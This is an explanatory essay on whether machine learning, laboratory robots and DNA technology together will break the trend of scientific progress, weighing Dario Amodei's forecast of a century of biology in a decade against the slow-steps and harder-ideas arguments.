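# Whether AI, laboratory automation and biotechnology together cause a break in the pace of research

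## What counts as a break in the pace of research

Biologists and chemists increasingly combine three technologies. Machine-learning software predicts how a molecule or cell will behave and picks the next experiment, robots run the experiment, and DNA technology lets researchers read, write and alter genetic material. Some scientists and AI developers expect the combination to compress decades of research into a few years. Others expect laboratories to get faster while progress stays on or near its existing path, because clinical trials, living cells and institutions limit how fast it can go. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "faster" can refer to several patterns of growth and to several things that might be growing.

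### The three technologies

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software fits a model to examples and uses it to predict new cases. A model fitted to measurements of thousands of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) can estimate how an unmeasured one will perform. Large language models, which learn mostly from text, can survey a literature, suggest hypotheses and draft experimental plans. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that such tools can generate thousands of candidate drug molecules in days, a job that would probably take researchers years.

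Laboratory automation is much older. The first automated system, a blood analyser, dates from the 1950s, according to R&D World's *The self-driving lab*. For decades afterwards, laboratory machines repeated steps that people had programmed. In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. An OECD essay by King, Peter and Courtney describes an early case, Adam, a "robot scientist" that looked for the unknown genes behind yeast enzymes with known functions. Each day, Adam started over 100 new experiments and took more than 10,000 growth measurements. A robot scientist uses each result to revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses, then selects the next experiments, taking into account the time and money they require. People still brought Adam its supplies and removed its waste. King and colleagues say that robotic grippers are clumsy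 with ordinary tubes and that many tasks in most laboratories are still manual.

Scientists can sequence DNA (read the order of its chemical letters), synthesise it to a written specification, and edit chosen letters inside a living cell. Sequencing has become very cheap. UMGC, the University of Minnesota's genomics centre, quotes $60 in reagents for a human genome at 30x depth, meaning that the machine reads each position about thirty times. Reagent prices understate the total cost, however. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs*, a vendor's page, acknowledges that the "$1,000 genome" left out labour, sample preparation and analysis. The Nobel laureate Frances Arnold told a workshop in 2024 that scientists can now read, write and edit DNA well but are still in the early phases of composing it, that is, designing sequences for abilities not found in nature.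 The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024) records her view that the main obstacle to creating enzymes from scratch is a shortage of suitable data for building AI models.

### One turn of the cycle

The three technologies meet in the design-build-test-learn cycle, the standard routine of synthetic biology. Suppose a team wants an enzyme that survives high temperatures.

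In the design step, a model might propose a hundred altered versions of a natural enzyme. In the build step, a supplier synthesises the DNA or the team edits an existing gene, robots move the DNA into bacteria or yeast, and sequencing confirms that each cell carries the intended version. In the test step, the cells grow and make the enzyme, and robots heat the samples and measure how much of the enzyme's activity remains. In the learn step, the team feeds the results back into the model, whose next proposals should be better. Specialised facilities called foundries automate much of the building and testing, and some now run experiments largely to produce training data for models, an approach biologists call "lab in the loop".

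A single project can need hundreds of cycles over months or years, according to R&D World. Robots save time mostly by shortening each cycle or fitting more variants into it, while better models reduce the number of cycles. Neither removes the wait while cells grow. As of 2025, the National Academies still classed a laboratory that runs the whole cycle by itself as a future capability, because existing foundries handle particular applications, are expensive and need plenty of human input.

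### Trends and breaks

A sustained trend is progress on some measure that continues at its past rate, usually a constant percentage a year. It can be very fast. Halving a cost every year for twenty years would transform a field, but the progress would still be on trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise distinguishes discontinuous progress in AI from progress that is fast but continuous.

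A jump is a one-off gain equal to many years of progress at the previous rate, after which the old rate may resume. Running laboratories for longer hours could contribute to one. King and colleagues point out that chemists occupy their laboratory space for only about 25% of a typical week. Robots that work around the clock could in principle quadruple the hours of use, after which no further increase in hours would be possible.

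A change of rate is a lasting shift to faster growth, without a sudden jump in level. For example, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

A "break in trend" is a jump, a change of rate or the start of self-reinforcing growth. In self-reinforcing growth, the rate keeps rising because each gain makes the next one easier.

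Better computers have always helped engineers design better computers, but such feedback causes a self-reinforcing break only if it is strong enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose a technology improves by 1% while the number of researchers and all other outside inputs stay fixed. If the flow of new improvements then rises by less than 1%, the percentage growth rate falls toward zero. If the flow rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate climbs by itself, though it may do so only until some part of the work that the technology cannot speed up becomes the bottleneck. Writers on AI have blurred this threshold by using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from a group that measures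 AI capabilities, lists some who apply the phrase to any feedback and others who reserve it for feedback strong enough to bring super-exponential growth.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump in progress, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived. A jump equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate is a moderate discontinuity, and one of 100 years or more is a large one. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

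Whether a change counts as a break depends heavily on the curve fitted to past data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 when measured against straight lines or exponentials, but none when measured against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than any exponential. AI Impacts therefore uses a separate label, "robust", for discontinuities where a researcher judged the old trend clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

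### A worked example

A field whose output doubles every 10 years grows by about 7% a year. A ten-year jump would double its output at once, and growth would then continue at the old rate. A change of rate might instead make output double every 5 years from now on. In the self-reinforcing case, the first doubling might still take 10 years, but each later one would take 80% as long as the one before, so the next three would take 8, 6.4 and 5.1 years. These intervals sum to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 years, so output would double infinitely many times before year 50.

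| Years from now | Old trend | Ten-year jump | Change of rate | Self-reinforcing growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 2.30 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 17 |
| 40 | 16 | 32 | 256 | 148 |
| 45 | 23 | 45 | 512 | 1,277 |

The last column follows a smooth curve through the doublings, (1 − t/50)^(−3.1), where t is years from now.

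Anyone would notice the jump, but the other two breaks are much harder to see early on. After two years the self-reinforcing field is slightly below the old trend, because a growth rate that climbs throughout the first decade has to start below that decade's average. The field whose growth rate changed is 15% above the old trend by then, but measures of research are so noisy that they could hide a gap of that size. If output is a count of about 50 important results a year, the old trend predicts 57 in year two and the faster one 66, while chance alone moves such a count by about 8 in either direction.

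AI Impacts' unit does not capture this change either. At the new rate, each year brings as much progress as two years did before, so each annual reading is only one year ahead of what the old rate would predict from the previous reading. No reading comes near the ten-year threshold, however long the faster growth lasts. This is a reason to treat a change of rate as a break in its own right.

The infinity at year 50 is not a literal prediction. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the mathematics for AI systems that improve AI, and most of it carries over to any output that feeds its own growth. He writes the speed of improvement as kA^r, where A is the current level and k is a constant. The exponent r is the quantity that Cunningham and colleagues compare with 1, and it is about 1.3 in the table's last column. If r is above 1, the curve reaches infinity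 at a finite date, which Ord takes as a sign that some other constraint must take over before then. World population followed such a curve until about 1960. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* notes that the original extrapolation reached infinity in 2026.

Ord also identifies what usually stops growth from reaching infinity by a fixed date. Each feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If that time cannot shrink toward zero, growth stays finite, though it can still outpace every exponential. This limit looks hard to avoid in biology, where a loop includes the growth of cells. It rules out infinite growth at year 50 but allows very fast growth before then.

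### Four things that might speed up

Each of these patterns describes change in a particular measure, and the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of curve. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin alone, from cotton cleaned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions to the value of cotton. For research, it helps to separate four levels, because a break at one may not reach the next: the capability of AI systems, the number of experiments a dollar buys, the rate of discoveries, and the arrival of benefits such as medicines.

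AI capability comes first, but gains in it may stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, but its usefulness in the wider economy does not accelerate. King and colleagues argue that better design software will have limited effect on drug discovery unless laboratories can make and test the designs with similar efficiency.

Experiments per dollar can also rise without a matching rise in discoveries. Chris Gibson of Recursion, a drug company, told the 2024 workshop that its automated laboratories run millions of experiments a week, but that it wants to use as few experiments as possible to identify drug candidates that will fail. Given that aim, a rising number of experiments is a poor measure of success. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) finds some tenfold speed-ups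 in the literature but warns that such figures often come from optimised set-ups or single sub-tasks, and that the size of a speed-up depends on whether the comparison is with people, a well-run laboratory or the best existing automation.

How quickly discoveries follow also varies by field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that theoretical subjects may accelerate first because software can check many of their results, whereas much of biomedicine must wait for physical tests. Benefits come later still. Arnold expects science in her field to advance faster than the ability to use it at scale. Her example is enzymes that could make substitutes for petroleum-based plastic. Even if chemists had them, many established industries would have to retool.

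The promise of decades of research in a few years is about discoveries and benefits, so neither a leap in AI capability nor a fall in the cost of experiments would be enough to show that it had been met. The question is whether machine learning, robots and DNA technology together will cause a jump, a change of rate or self-reinforcing growth on any of the four levels, and if so, on which. A further question is whether a break on the earlier levels will lead to one on the later levels.

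## The case for a century of biology in a decade

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and used to do research in biology and neuroscience. If he is right, each year would bring about as much progress as ten years do now, and the gains would reach patients as well as laboratories.

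Amodei's forecast depends on what he calls powerful AI, a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone on tasks lasting weeks and do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and running laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

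He expects that science would then move at a pace between two extremes, and that the pace would vary from task to task. He rejects the view that superior intelligence would solve everything within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the view that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add almost nothing.

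### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, an input's marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as an input and asking how much a given task would benefit from more of it, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task needs.

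He names five things that can limit progress. The first is the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals don't grow faster when the experimenter is more intelligent, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vast increase in computing power would extend predictions only slightly. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and fears, which in his view have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth limit is the laws of physics.

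He thinks the main limits in biology are speed, data and complexity, and that the three are closely linked. A cell has so many interacting parts that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them, so biologists can have huge datasets and still lack clear answers. He recalls that he often couldn't tell from his own protein measurements which type of cell, or which part of the cell, a protein came from.

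Amodei regards most of these limits as temporary. An AI system that had to wait for animal experiments might develop a cell culture to answer the same question sooner. It might also design an instrument to collect missing data, or help reform the rules for clinical trials. He therefore expects bottlenecks to constrain AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around more of them over time. The essay doesn't estimate how quickly this would happen, although the speed matters a great deal for a forecast that covers only 5 to 10 years.

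### From a few discoveries to a tenfold rate

The forecast for biology rests on four premises:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. What mostly limits the rate of these discoveries is a shortage of talented, creative researchers.
3. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.
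4. Powerful AI could do a biologist's whole job, including directing robots and people in the laboratory.

If all four premises hold, powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often, and Amodei expects most other advances in biology and medicine to follow from those discoveries. Historians of science could check the first three premises now, at least roughly, but the fourth can only be partly tested because it concerns systems that do not yet exist.

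Amodei argues that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR (a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool), DNA sequencing, advanced microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He thinks tools like these matter so much because they let thousands of other researchers measure or alter living things precisely, which helps overcome the complexity of biology and the lack of data. He cites the biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas as sources of scientific progress.

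His figures of "one a year" and "over half" are rough judgements, not based on a count. A researcher could test them by asking biologists to list the major discoveries of each decade and then tracing how many later findings and medicines relied on each discovery. The result would depend on how the biologists separate one discovery from another, since "microscopy" could count as one or thirty.

The conclusion also depends on the share of progress that these discoveries drive. If they drove exactly half and the other half stayed at its old pace, a tenfold rise in the first half would speed up the whole by only 5.5 times. That would still yield 55 years of progress in ten, within Amodei's range, but only about 27 years in five. The full tenfold gain depends on his further claim that nearly everything else follows from the big discoveries.

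Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that more intelligence would bring more such discoveries. First, a tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck or the number of experiments. Second, many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it for general gene editing. Third, successful projects have often been small, improvised efforts that few people thought promising, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.

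Each of these observations has another possible explanation. Scientists who make one major discovery tend to attract funding, equipment and good students, so a second discovery need not reflect talent alone. The long wait for CRISPR editing shows a shortage of insight only if the other necessary knowledge and tools already existed. Small projects vastly outnumber large ones, so they would produce many of the breakthroughs even if each had a poor chance of success. To settle the matter, a historian would need to look at failures too, including good ideas that came early and went nowhere because nobody could yet test them. A historian could also check whether major discoveries became more frequent as the number of biologists grew, as they should have if talent is the main limit.

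**Discoveries in parallel.** Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Editing a chosen gene with CRISPR, for example, requires knowing its sequence, so DNA sequencing had to come first. Amodei accepts that such chains exist but believes that many major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent. He thinks someone could make hundreds of them by connecting facts that biologists already know. He suggests the next ones might include more selective gene editing, control over how stem cells develop, and ways to switch the immune system on against cancer and off in autoimmune disease. Mapping which past discoveries relied on which would show how long the chains have usually been.

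Amodei envisages a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students, and invents new methods of measurement. The usual objection is that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce better data, which he considers the most common misunderstanding of his case. As evidence that such a system is possible, he cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProteo, which designs new ones. Both beat methods that scientists had refined for decades. He concedes that they are narrow tools, and neither runs a laboratory.

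More direct evidence has begun to appear, but it is hard to interpret. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that Anthropic's researchers set around 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database, and that the company credits them with finding a system that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic's own experts do not know what the system does, so it is unclear whether biologists will find a use for it. Searching a database is also the part of a biologist's job that does not require a laboratory.

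*Levers for Biological Progress*, an Asimov Press response to Amodei, accepts his vision but objects that he mostly passes over the laboratory tools that would have to improve first, and that many of today's bottlenecks are physical rather than computational. Biologists often cannot predict whether a gene moved from a plant into a bacterium will make a working protein, and a powerful AI might not be able to either until someone had collected much better data. Amodei's case therefore assumes, though he says little about it, that there would be enough laboratories for millions of virtual biologists to test their ideas.

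### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei calls the tenfold speed-up a guess and does not derive it. He can imagine 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, even though that is the same average pace as 1,000 years in ten.

The pace of research can mean latency, the time one project takes, or throughput, the number of projects that finish in a given period. Suppose a new kind of microscope needs four rounds of design and testing, and each round takes nine months. The project lasts three years, however many AI systems work on it. A thousand similar projects, run side by side, would also last three years. Their total output over a decade could be enormous, but none of it would arrive in the first year. Amodei believes that most major advances need a minimum number of rounds, because some facts about nature can only be learned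 by trying things. Better-chosen experiments could reduce the number of rounds, but he does not expect them to eliminate the need for them.

For the same reason, Amodei's case does not need self-reinforcing growth. He writes in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI, but that this will matter less for science than people might imagine, because the pace of research depends more on things other than intelligence as the systems get smarter.

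His argument also requires the discoveries to reach patients in time, and he argues that trials of highly effective drugs could take about a year. He then considers what biologists would achieve in a century without AI, and argues that AI could bring it about in a decade. The list includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most genetic disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

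Amodei warns that the list has no rigorous method behind it. Some items also go beyond the trends he cites. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% drop would take almost 150 years. He describes another doubling of lifespan as "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that the earlier gain came largely from preventing deaths in childhood, whereas the next would require slowing ageing. He adds that a doubled lifespan may be impossible to confirm within the ten years.

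### When the clock starts

The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI exists. In 2024 Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026, or could take much longer. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he guessed that AI would be better than all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). A year later, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. If it does arrive within one to two years of that essay, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2038.

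He has since argued for a delay. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him in September as saying that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A slowdown of that length would probably delay the medical benefits too.

In July 2026 Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around science. The last two fit his framework because they are limits other than intelligence, but they also suggest that better models alone would not be enough.

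His more recent statements seem closer to naming a calendar date. In a post that August, he repeated the tenfold claim and said he expected early signs of progress from Anthropic's work in biology within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. In September, he said that curing most diseases in the next 5 to 10 years was possible if AI could be applied at every stage of biomedical research, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026). The essay's prediction is much harder to prove wrong, because its deadline is counted from the arrival of powerful AI, and people may disagree about whether that has happened.

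### The view from an autonomous laboratory

Jason Kelly, the founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds autonomous laboratories, also expects AI to change how science works, but for a different reason. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he describes a project in which an OpenAI model planned experiments for Ginkgo's robots to make proteins more cheaply with the contents of broken-open cells. By Kelly's account, the model beat the best published result after four design-build-test-learn cycles and was 40% better after six.

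Kelly says the model designed sensible experiments, not unusually brilliant ones, and the robots could run them around the clock. He would next put a hundred AI scientists in charge of one robotic laboratory, each with its own hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease. Every day they would exchange all their raw data, including data from failed experiments that might help with another hypothesis. Human laboratories usually share only polished conclusions, in papers that appear every year or two. Kelly also expects automation to make each experiment much cheaper.

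This supports the idea that AI can do more of a biologist's job, but it fits poorly with Amodei's view that talent is the scarce input, because the advantage in Kelly's project came from running many experiments and learning from them quickly. The two accounts may apply to different kinds of work, since improving a known recipe is very different from inventing the next CRISPR. Kelly's plan also assumes a robotic laboratory that can run any experiment a human one can, and he admits that building it is a difficult engineering problem.

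Both men would profit if investors and customers believed them. Ginkgo needs buyers for its laboratories, and Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI. Outsiders can check his premises about past discoveries against the historical record, but the companies' own results, such as the enzyme search and the protein project, are weaker evidence until independent laboratories have repeated them.

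## The case for faster research without a break

Amodei assumes in his forecast that a shortage of talent is the main limit on research. Two other arguments conclude that AI and robots will speed up a lot of laboratory work but leave overall progress near its trend. The slow-steps argument is that most of a research project is waiting for cells, animals, patients, approvals and money, and smarter software shortens little of that. The harder-ideas argument is that each advance makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress has always needed better tools and more researchers, and AI may only keep the old rate going. These arguments rest on different evidence, and one could be wrong even if the other is right, though people often conflate them.

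### Waiting for cells, approvals and money

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists what holds up biomedical projects. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months to produce any money, and most proposals need years of revision first. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some diseases only show up once the mice have aged. Ethics boards, biosafety committees and university lawyers add more months, and a journal's reviewers can ask for revisions that take years. AI helps mostly with reading papers, suggesting hypotheses and analysing data. If reading and hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Blekhman offers the 5% only as an illustration, and the time saved depends heavily on the true figure.

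Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that set out to prove the opposite. The company says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do so, it built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the time savings came from rebuilding the laboratory, not from the AI. But the example also supports Amodei's case, because it suggests that a determined company can remove delays that look like fixed features of research. It can't remove all of them, since data from a mouse after one day won't show whether a drug keeps people alive.

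A related claim is that biologists have plenty of hypotheses and too few measurements. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) argues that intelligence isn't the main bottleneck in many scientific problems, and that most don't need an Einstein. A 2026 essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, explains why AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat. DeepMind had a huge, standardised collection of known protein structures to learn from. It knew exactly what the model should produce, and biologists already had ways to check the answers.

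Cancer offers none of these advantages. It is more than 200 diseases, and a treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. Biologists have to kill a cell to measure its contents, so they can't follow the same tumour cell as it evolves. Old laboratory records are plentiful, but the chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can clean and sort them all.

The usual reply is that a superintelligent system would need fewer measurements and could simulate the rest. The Transformer essay answers that weather forecasters have equations for the atmosphere, whereas nobody has a complete list of what the human body contains, let alone the rules it follows. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to simulate a patient from first principles, but a weaker one to Amodei, who expects AI to run experiments and invent instruments. Still, running more experiments in parallel would produce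 more results without making each experiment faster, so a ten-year follow-up would still take ten years. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, makes the same point about trials that measure survival.

Robots may not be able to run many of these experiments soon, either. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology, because the work requires constant small decisions based on faint signals and nobody can build anything like a human hand.

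### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general version of the slow-steps argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and people and organisations slowly changing how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a leap in AI capability need not cause a leap in products or working practices.

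Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because companies couldn't safely put bad software on the roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI has to learn through experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy. Their comparison fits clinical research much better than work on yeast or enzymes, where a failed experiment usually harms nobody.

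Organisations also need time to find out what a technology is good for. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity still had no visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Blekhman expects something similar in science, and thinks funders, ethics boards and journals will have to change before AI makes much difference.

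Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, go further and argue that AI might reduce the pace of progress. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. In their view, one likely cause is that scientists can only read so many papers. As the number of papers grows, readers stick to work that is already famous, and new ideas get less attention. Universities make matters worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. If so, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up progress, because the bottleneck is how much scientists can read.

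They describe two other dangers. Scientists who use machine learning without understanding it make mistakes, which have already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Accurate predictions can also keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well by adding more and more small circles to the orbits. AI could likewise improve predictions in other fields without correcting the theory, giving researchers less reason to look for a better one.

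The evidence for a slowdown is suggestive but not strong. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had been published in the previous 20 years, compared with only 50% for 2015. Major discoveries may have become rarer, or committees may take longer to recognise them. Another measure, which uses citations to identify papers that disrupt their fields, fails to identify AlphaFold as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures have flaws, and say that the decline in progress relative to funding and the number of researchers is much clearer than any decline in total progress.

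A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, whereas Amodei and others mean very different future systems. The objection seems right about the coding errors, which better models might avoid or even find. It also weakens the point about attention. A hundred AI scientists that share all their raw data, as Jason Kelly imagines, would not be limited to what a human can read, though people would still have to decide which results to fund, trust and use.

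Supporters of the slow-steps argument concede quite a lot, though they all deny that better AI is enough by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, perhaps even through AI that improves itself. Their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, says that their thesis would still hold because benefits arrive only when people deploy the technology. In May 2026, they acknowledged in the newsletter growing evidence that AI agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. Blekhman expects large gains eventually, if institutions change. The Transformer essay calls AI "game-changing where data already exists".

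### Harder ideas and better tools

The harder-ideas argument starts from an economic finding. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. Bloom and colleagues found this assumption to be false almost everywhere they looked. Growth stayed roughly steady only because the number of researchers kept rising.

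Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. To measure research effort, they divided semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at the same pace. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year.

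If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have brought 18 times the growth rate, and the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled about every six weeks. Instead, each doubling needed on average about 14% more research effort than the one before. An engineer in 1990 or 2010 could have pointed to remarkable new tools and methods, but the industry needed all of them to keep doubling at the same rate.

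The size of the decline depends on whose research is counted. The broadest measure gives a 26-fold fall in productivity, and the most conservative industry-wide one gives 8-fold. Counting only Intel gives 347-fold, but that is a poor guide to the industry, since Intel did just 0.4% of its research in 1971. The size also depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, so a team that added the same number of transistors every year would appear less and less productive. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are still the right measure for judging whether progress will stay on an exponential trend.

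The pattern extends beyond chips. Crop yields in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year from 1960, while research on better corn and soybean seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. But cotton research became more productive if the count includes crop protection, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s.

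A study by Bloom and colleagues used figures for the whole United States to test whether new fields, such as gene editing, make up for falling research productivity in old ones. The figures include any gains from new fields, but they still show that research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or about 5.1% a year, while research effort has risen 23-fold. In a passage that New England Diary quotes, Bloom and colleagues conclude that the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth in income per person constant.

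No country can keep doubling its scientific workforce forever. AI and laboratory robots might supply the next few doublings. That would be extremely valuable, because progress would slow down without them, but it would only keep progress on trend.

Biologists have already seen a series of new tools extend a trend in this way. In an essay on biomedical progress, Markov Bio describes how researchers increased the number of single cells whose gene activity they could measure at once. Labelling samples so that they could be processed together raised the number to about 100, and tiny fluid circuits raised it to about 1,000. Liquid-handling robots then raised it to several thousand, droplets to tens of thousands, and chemical barcodes to hundreds of thousands. Each method was a breakthrough, and the robots were one step in a period of steady exponential growth. But new tools don't always keep progress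 on its existing trend. The same essay shows that the cost of DNA sequencing fell much faster than its trend between 2007 and about 2010, then returned to roughly its old rate of decline.

### How much extra effort would cause a break?

The chip figures can also show what a sudden increase in research effort might do. If difficulty depends only on how far chips have already come, the growth rate is proportional to research effort divided by the 0.19 power of transistor count. That exponent reproduces the 18-fold rise. The table shows how much progress different levels of effort would produce, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

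| Research effort | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its current level | 8 | 13 | 19 |
| Keeps growing by 6.7% a year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Rises tenfold at once, then grows by 6.7% a year | 35 | 50 | 73 |
| Rises a thousandfold at once, then grows by 6.7% a year | 102 | 118 | 142 |

A sudden tenfold rise in research effort would bring 35 years of progress in ten. The lead over the old trend would then level off at about 34 years, because harder problems would use up the extra effort and growth would return to its old rate. A thousandfold rise would bring a century of progress in a decade, the pace Amodei predicts for biology.

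So harder ideas alone can't rule out his forecast, because a lot depends on how quickly research effort rises. At the rate the United States has managed since the 1930s, a tenfold increase takes about 54 years, which would only continue the trend.

Millions of AI researchers may also not amount to a thousandfold rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by spending, which pays for equipment and materials as well as people, so AI systems without laboratories would add much less by that measure. Researchers also duplicate one another's work, especially when their numbers grow quickly. The table is about chips, where the industry could build and test new designs without waiting for patients, and the results for biology might be better or worse.

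### Where the two arguments disagree

If the slow-steps argument is right, a laboratory that starts testing ten times as many enzymes gets useful ones to market no sooner, because the results wait for whatever stage comes next. If the harder-ideas argument is right, the extra tests do lead to better enzymes, but as the easy improvements run out, each further 10% gain takes more tests than the last. Faster grant decisions and ethics reviews would help reduce that wait but would not make the enzymes easier to improve.

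Narayanan and Kapoor cite Bloom and colleagues' figures as evidence of a slowdown, but they reject the usual explanation that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. They say this can at best partly explain slowdowns within fields, because better tools keep opening new fields with easy problems. They put more weight on publishing incentives and overloaded readers. Those may well matter in universities, but they don't explain well why chip companies, which were pursuing a measurable target under commercial pressure, still needed 18 times the effort to sustain Moore's law.

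The slow-steps argument would be much weaker if ordinary laboratories began to finish whole projects, from funding to confirmed result, several times faster without rebuilding themselves as Capable did. It would also be weaker if AI could reliably predict what happens in whole animals from existing data. Faster literature reviews would not be evidence for or against it.

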